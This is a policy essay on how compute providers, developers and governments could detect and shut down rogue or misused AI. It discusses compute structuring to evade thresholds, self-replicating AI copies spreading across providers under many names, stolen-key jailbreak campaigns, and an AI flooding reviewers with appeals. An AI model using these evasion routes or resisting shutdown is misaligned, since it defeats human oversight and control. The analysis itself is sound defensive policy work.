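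A customer can make a large job harder to recognise by splitting it among several accounts or providers. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transfer so that each part falls below the amount a bank must report. In their AAAI conference paper *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that providers could catch a developer who tried to hide a large training run this way.

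In the first stage of their method, each provider marks a job as possible training if its total computing, its speed or the data flowing between its machines exceeds a threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations for the total, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the rescinded US executive order. In the second stage, the providers or a central body add up each customer's marked jobs. They add jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if those jobs exchanged a lot of data.

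Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations into 12 equal jobs at four providers. Each job is a tenth of the size that a developer had to report under the order, but ten times the lower threshold. The providers therefore mark all 12, and adding them up reveals that the customer is splitting a larger run.

The method also measures speed, so an inspector can act before the total builds up. Seferis and Fist would flag any customer computing fast enough to train a leading model within three or four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, or a thousand fast chips running continuously. A slower customer could escape notice but would finish with an outdated model.

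Disguising the jobs doesn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity to a training run but can't remove the computing the run requires. The method's main weakness is that separate jobs might one day train a model together while exchanging almost no data. Researchers have already cut the data exchanged by a factor of about 500, though only for models with up to a billion weights.

This is a good argument, but Seferis and Fist did not test it on a real cloud. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, and that all of them verify their customers and share what they find. Today, providers share their findings only partially. The number of suitable providers may also be growing, since the largest AI developers now rent from neoclouds as well as hyperscalers.

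The method would not catch a rogue AI spreading copies of itself, because the copies would be running inference and each would use far less compute than a training run. Even at full speed, the single GPU that runs Qwen3.6-27B (an A100, which performs about 3 × 10^14 operations a second) would take about a century to reach 10^24 operations. A thousand copies could together reach that total in about five weeks, but someone would have to know to add up their operations, and the copies could be running under a thousand different names.

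Pooling records would still be useful, but to connect scattered copies, providers would have to compare something other than customers' names, such as payment details, the addresses the machines contact, or the tools they leave behind. Hugging Face and OpenAI made their connection in July in much the same way.

### When one provider is slow

Suppose a rogue AI has 100 copies, spread evenly over five providers. Four of the providers remove their copies within an hour, which leaves 20 on the fifth. If the number of copies there doubles every day, there will be 640 after five days, more than six times the original 100.

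| When the fifth provider acts | Copies running by then | Rent for one GPU per copy, per day |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 hour | About 21 | About $500–1,000 |
| After 1 day | 40 | $960–1,920 |
| After 2 days | 80 | $1,920–3,840 |
| After 3 days | 160 | $3,840–7,680 |
| After 4 days | 320 | $7,680–15,360 |
| After 5 days | 640 | $15,360–30,720 |

Four of the five providers removed their copies within an hour. This eliminated 80% of the copies but set the AI back by only 2.3 days, the time that 20 copies need to grow back to 100. Acting within a minute would have prevented only about two more copies. The fifth provider waited five days, and acting one day sooner would have prevented 320. The slowest provider therefore matters more than the fastest. The four quick responses were still valuable, since there would have been 3,200 copies if all five providers had waited five days.

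The example assumes that the copies on the fifth provider can't return to the other four, which is reasonable if those four stay alert. In the Palisade experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a provider that removes every new copy within an hour leaves each one little time to make another.

Daily doubling is a guess. In the later stages of the Palisade experiments, about 6% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, a copy that made one attempt an hour would produce about 1.4 new copies a day, slightly more than daily doubling requires. But it would need an endless supply of easy targets with GPUs, and nobody has shown that one exists. After five days, there would be only about 63 copies if they doubled every three days, as they might on household devices, and 20,480 if they doubled every 12 hours.

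A shortage of GPUs would probably stop the growth first. The 640 copies would need at least 640 GPUs. If the fifth provider had only 200 to spare, the growth would end during the fourth day, unless the AI pushed out paying customers, who would complain.

The AI might also run out of money. By the fifth day it would owe as much as $30,000 a day in rent, and a customer whose bill doubles every day stands out. An AI using stolen machines pays no rent, so cost would limit it only if the charges alarmed the victims.

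The calculation also assumes a small model. A leading model needs far more hardware, and the AI would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems. If each copy took 16 GPUs (an invented figure), 640 copies would need 10,240 GPUs, and the 200 spare GPUs would hold only 12 copies. Providers would therefore have more trouble containing some weaker models than the most capable one. A rogue AI might spread a weaker open-weight model instead of itself, as Claude and GPT did in the experiments when the researchers told them to.

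Finally, the example assumes that the providers don't share evidence. If the four quick ones sent theirs to the fifth after the first hour, and it acted by the end of the day, it would have 40 copies to remove instead of 640. The warning would have to describe what to look for, since the copies on the fifth provider might be under other names and not attacking anyone. If the fifth provider were a bulletproof host, the others would have to warn its suppliers instead.

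## Should the power rest with providers, developers or governments?

Compute providers, developers and governments can all shut down an AI. The developer can stop running its model or ban whoever is misusing it, and a government can order the developer or the provider to act. The three learn about problems in different ways and answer to different people for their mistakes.

| | Compute provider | Developer | Government |
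|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds if software decides, days or weeks if people do | Seconds to block a key, but it may take weeks to notice the misuse | About a day in June 2026 |
| Information | Traffic, bills, orders to the cloud, abuse reports | Requests to the model and the model's reasoning | Intelligence, and whatever companies report |
| Reach | Anything on its own machines | Only the copies it runs | Any company its laws cover |
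| Accountability | Contracts that cap damages | Its own policies and its contracts | Courts and legislators, though it may keep its reasons secret |

### What a developer can stop

A developer can ban a customer about as easily as a compute provider can suspend one. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators work out who is behind an operation "where the evidence allows", then ban the accounts involved. Like a provider, a developer can therefore act without knowing who is responsible. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period.

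Developers have the advantage of being able to read what customers ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic saw the instructions to slant real articles for different audiences, while the company hosting the sites would have seen only web pages. Anthropic removed the account before the sites had many readers.

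But a developer can't follow an operation once it moves beyond the model. Anthropic says it can't see influence operations once they go live, and has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data. It found one Russian operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used one stolen customer key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political groups, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests. A developer that blocks a stolen key also cuts off the customer it belongs to, so developers have to worry about false positives just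 as compute providers do.

Often the developer and the compute provider can each stop only part of an operation, so both have to act to end it. One criminal used ten AWS machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. Anthropic could ban the criminal from Claude, which helped build the tools, but the ten machines could keep searching. If AWS switched off the machines, the criminal could rent others and ask Claude to set them up.

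A developer can do very little about a copy of its model on someone else's machine, because it has no account to ban and no way to recall the weights. This applies to stolen models and to every open-weight model, including the Qwen models that copied themselves in the Palisade tests. At best, the developer can tell compute providers what the weights file looks like and hope they are able and willing to search for it.

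Developers also have to judge their own products, and they don't always judge them strictly, as when OpenAI let its test continue in June.

### How the US government shut down Fable 5

A government can overrule a developer that doesn't want to act. The US government did this to Anthropic in June 2026, over a model that had not gone rogue.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own statements give this sequence:

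| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11, night | Amazon tells officials about its researchers' report |
| Friday, June 12, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a formal directive |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
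| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable |

The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's call and less than five hours after the government's formal directive. Most web hosts take longer to respond to a malware complaint. But the government had evidence from Amazon, and Anthropic complied with the directive. The government would have needed longer to find the problem itself or to force a company that refused.

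The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. An official told Axios that talks had gone on for hours that morning. Both accounts could be true if officials had discussed the safeguards without calling the problem a national security threat.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American companies that were using the models to find and fix weaknesses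 in their software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries.

The evidence that has become public was too weak to justify cutting off every Fable user for more than two weeks. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A source who knew the government's thinking replied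 that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. That may be a fair criticism of Anthropic's manner, but it is not evidence that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. A narrower order could have required that filter from the start and left the rest of the service running.

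The legal basis was also awkward. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the government most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular buyers in China, but never for anything as broad as this. Some people suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they were right because Commerce published neither the order nor its reasons.

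The order reached further than any compute provider could. Customers could use Fable through AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft or Anthropic itself, so if Amazon had removed it from AWS, they could have gone elsewhere. Commerce ended access through all four with one order to Anthropic. But this worked because Anthropic had the only copies of the weights. Commerce could not have shut down an open-weight model with an order to its developer.

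### Turning the right into a duty

A compute provider may suspend a dangerous customer but usually doesn't have to. Several proposals would have changed that, at least for the largest AI workloads.

Heim and colleagues wanted providers to become "enforcers" of AI rules. If the law required a licence to train a very powerful model, a provider would have to refuse computing power to any developer without one. They compared this to aviation, where airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. Airlines apply rules written by the government, whereas AWS writes its own rules and decides who has broken them. An enforcer would therefore have less discretion than AWS has now, which would make its decisions more predictable and easier to challenge.

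Heim and colleagues' scheme concentrates on customers who use enough computing power to build the most advanced models. That keeps the burden small, but it would miss a rogue AI running a small model on one rented GPU. They also warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker rules unless many governments join in.

The US government began with identity checks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The worry was that foreign hackers were renting American machines, attacking from them and disappearing before anyone could trace them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

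The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required cloud providers to collect and verify a foreign customer's name, address, payment details and contact information, and to certify every year that they were doing so. Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries. A provider with a good programme for deterring abuse could have asked for an exemption from the identity checks, which suggests that Commerce cared more about stopping attacks than about collecting documents.

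In January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's order, which was the basis for the reporting duty, but left his own 2021 order in place. The Commerce Department does not seem to have issued a final rule. If it hasn't, American providers still have no general duty to verify who their customers are.

Such a rule would have made it somewhat harder for a rogue AI to open an account. A provider has to check American customers too in order to find out which ones are foreign, so an AI couldn't avoid the check by giving a US address. But criminals already get past identity checks. One group in Anthropic's misuse report used software to pass them at exchanges and marketplaces, then kept the verified accounts for later. It also sent people to fake verification pages that passed their details on to the real service, and took over the sessions once the victims had proved their identities. A rogue AI could do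 the same, or hijack the account of a customer who had already passed the check.

Identity checks would help more after a suspension, when a provider needs to reach the real customer or recognise someone it has already banned. They could also have limited the damage in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off its American users only because it could not tell them apart from foreigners.

California's legislature went further with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. If a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, it would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models. The operator would also have had to identify the customer and ask about its plans.

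The clause would have required the operator to be able to shut the customer down, but it contained no rule on when to do so. The requirement would still have been useful, because a provider that has planned and tested a shutdown is less likely to take down a whole platform by mistake, as Google did with Railway.

The clause covered only clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. That would take 100,000 chips performing 10^15 operations per second each, and at full speed they could reach the bill's training threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Most of the places where a rogue AI might hide are far smaller. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Whether or not he was right about the whole bill, his objection applies well to this clause, because a small model that spreads can be harder to stop than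 a large one that stays in a single data centre.

California's later AI law, SB 53, has no such clause. In Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (US Senate, 2024) used the same threshold of 10^20 operations per second and would have created a federal office to oversee advanced models, AI chips and infrastructure providers. Five senators introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

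### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), now before Congress, focuses on AI developers. It would require certain companies to be able to stop their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026.

A company is bound only if it meets all of these conditions:

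- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, or a product that includes such a system.
- It makes the system available to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, remove users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. They would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. In the Palisade test, a model copied itself through three countries in under three hours.

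The Secretary could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. An AI causes a covered incident if it:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
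- hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The last condition does not require any damage, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. But the incident must already have happened, so a strong suspicion that an AI was about to escape would not be enough. AWS, by contrast, can suspend a customer for something that "could" do harm.

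An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out as soon as practicable, keep the weights and records, tell users if it can, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

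The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely meets the revenue condition takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to disobey. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the larger fine for a long time.

The bill does not name compute providers. It might bind AWS as a seller of AI models through its Bedrock service, if those models earned enough. It would not bind AWS as the owner of a machine on which a customer runs a model, because the customer operates the model. If someone stole a model and ran it at a neocloud, the Secretary could order the developer to shut the model down, but the developer couldn't reach the stolen copy, and the bill gives the Secretary no power over the neocloud. The department would have to update the definitions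 every year, so it might try to include compute providers later, but a court could object that Congress wrote the law for companies that operate AI systems.

The bill also may not cover the July 2026 attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once agents are loose on the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and it would still cover only a model that the company offers to others.

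The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless says the bill addresses both the July attack and the Fable shutdown, for which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". The draft text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, which may explain why it fits the attack so poorly. It isn't clear that the bill would have covered Fable either. Amazon's researchers had got around the model's safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, caused a disaster or pursued a goal of its own.

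In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, someone would have to reintroduce it. His chances may be better in the next session, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

### The case for provider power, and against it

Supporters of provider power can point out that a provider doesn't need a warrant. It owns the machine and the customer has agreed to its rules, so it can stop an attack at any hour without waiting for a judge. Opponents reply that a judge with no stake in the matter checks the evidence before a business is taken offline, whereas Google suspended Ayer's company three times and never fully explained the third suspension.

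Both sides have a point, but about different stages of a suspension. In the first hour of an attack, there is seldom time for a hearing, and a paused machine can be restarted. By the third day, there has been plenty of time for a hearing, and a shop whose machines are still paused can't recover three days of lost sales. Providers' ability to act without a warrant is therefore a good reason to let them act first, but a poor reason to let them make the final decision.

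A stronger argument for leaving the power with providers is that they control the machines directly. If only the government had the power to shut down rented machines, it would still have to ask an engineer at the provider to do it, which adds a step. The provider also has most of the evidence. In June 2026, officials relied on Amazon for the evidence and on Anthropic for the shutdown. The officials mainly added compulsion, which matters only when a company is unwilling to act.

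Supporters also argue that having many independent providers is safer than having one authority, since one may notice what the others miss. Whether it is safer depends on how the AI is spread across them. Suppose a rogue AI is using five providers, and each has an 80% chance of stopping it in time (an invented figure). If the AI needs all five because each does a different part of the work, any one of them can stop it, and the chance that at least one does is 99.97%. If the AI can survive on any one of them, as it could with a complete copy of itself at each, all five have to act, and the chance of that is 33%.

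The same arithmetic applies to honest customers. If each provider has a 2% chance of wrongly suspending a customer in a given year, a company that needs all five to run has nearly a 10% chance of being taken offline. Railway had the same weakness because it could not run without Google.

These figures assume that providers decide independently. They may not, because they could buy the same detection software, copy one another or give in to the same official.

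Opponents also worry about commercial bias. A provider could delay suspending a customer who pays well, or suspend a rival too readily. Supporters can answer that a provider with a reputation for sabotaging its tenants would lose them. That is probably true over several years, but it wouldn't help a start-up that is suspended the day before it launches a competing product. Amazon's report on Fable shows how hard it can be to judge a provider's motives. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown, but it also develops its own models.

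Governments have biases too, as the suspicions about Anthropic's treatment suggest. They can also put pressure on companies without issuing an order. According to DW, OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners around the same time. One person familiar with the Fable order told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." If that is right, leaving the power with companies offers less protection from political pressure than it seems to. An official who could not legally shut down a critic's website might only have to hint to the company hosting it.

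Spreading the power among many companies would make it harder for officials to pressure providers, but three providers account for about three fifths of cloud spending, so an official could cover most of the market by contacting only those three. A public law with written conditions and a right of appeal to a court would at least require the official to give a reason.

The hardest objection for supporters of provider power to answer is that it leaves gaps. Providers do not have to tell each other what they find, and some will not act at all. Competition may make this worse, because strict providers lose customers to lax ones. Only a government can fine a host for ignoring a dangerous machine or send police to seize it, and only within its own borders.

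### Protection, warnings and a short freeze

Some designs would keep the provider's speed while giving someone else a say in what happens next.

The simplest option is to protect providers from lawsuits when they suspend a workload in good faith. US banks have a similar protection, since a customer can't sue a bank for reporting a suspicious transaction to the government. This would change little for ordinary cloud customers, because their contracts already cap the damages. It would matter more for leading AI developers with specially negotiated contracts, and for claims by outsiders such as the users of a suspended website.

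Legal protection could give providers even less reason to check before acting. Lawmakers could require a provider, as a condition of that protection, to record its evidence, stop no more than it needs to, preserve the customer's data and answer an appeal within a day. A provider that cut off a whole platform because of one bad tenant would then have to show that it could not have stopped that tenant alone. Even with these conditions, legal protection would only help a provider that already wanted to act.

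Shared warnings would do more to address the gaps between providers, and would help most at the slowest provider, where a rogue AI has the most time to spread. Banks again offer a model, because US law lets them tell one another about customers they suspect of laundering money. Compute providers could exchange the addresses that suspect machines contact, the keys they use and descriptions of the files they leave behind.

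A warning can also spread a mistake. Suppose one provider wrongly suspends a security company for scanning the internet, and four others suspend it because of the first provider's warning. The company is offline at all five, and each provider can point to the other four as evidence. To avoid this, providers should include the evidence, such as traffic records, and its source in each warning. Another provider could then check for the same behaviour on its own machines, and would notice if two warnings relied on the same abuse report.

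The companies would also need to agree on how serious a warning is. After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks are rated by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. With such a scale, officials might have seen that the method in Amazon's report added very little to existing tools. A similar scale could rate suspicious workloads by whether they are attacking outsiders, whether they are copying themselves and how fast they are spreading.

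The most promising design is a short pause followed by an outside review. A provider with reasonable suspicion would pause the machines involved for up to 24 hours, keeping their memory and disks intact, and immediately send its evidence to an independent reviewer. It would need the reviewer's approval to keep the machines paused for longer. The reviewer would decide whether the machines had probably done what the provider said and whether the pause covered too much, but would not have to work out who was behind the activity.

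A reviewer on duty around the clock could have restored Raisup's account at DigitalOcean, or Ayer's at Google Cloud, within a day. A review would not have helped Railway, which was harmed because Google stopped everything at once, so a freeze should be narrow even if it has a time limit.

The reviewers might need fewer staff than it seems. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 1,019 accounts. If the provider first threw out the obvious mistakes and only a tenth of the accounts needed an outside review, at half an hour each, the reviewers would have about 50 hours of work, which several people could finish in a day.

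It is harder to decide what should happen if the reviewers don't finish in time. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government's order stays in force if officials don't respond, which gives them little reason to hurry. But if a freeze ended automatically at the deadline, a rogue AI could flood the reviewers with appeals from many accounts and wait. A reasonable compromise would be to restart the machines after 24 hours but keep blocking their outgoing connections and the creation of new machines. Most websites could then serve visitors again, while an AI on the machine would find it much harder to spread.

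Someone would also have to appoint the reviewers. Judges are the most independent, and US federal courts can already issue emergency orders lasting up to 14 days without hearing the other side. But few judges could assess network traffic at short notice. A government agency could hire the right experts, though after the Fable order customers might doubt that it would resist political pressure. The best choice would probably be a panel of technical experts that publishes its reasons and whose decisions can be appealed to a court. The panel should not be able to order a freeze itself, so that an official who wanted to silence somebody would have to persuade both a provider and the panel.

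Bulletproof hosts would ignore all of this. They refuse to act on abuse, so they have no use for legal protection and won't ask anyone to review a freeze. A government order would add the most against these hosts. If one refused to stop a machine that was attacking others, a court could order the larger companies that supply its machines and carry its traffic to cut the host off. The host's honest customers would lose service too, so the court should first give the host a few hours to stop the machine itself.
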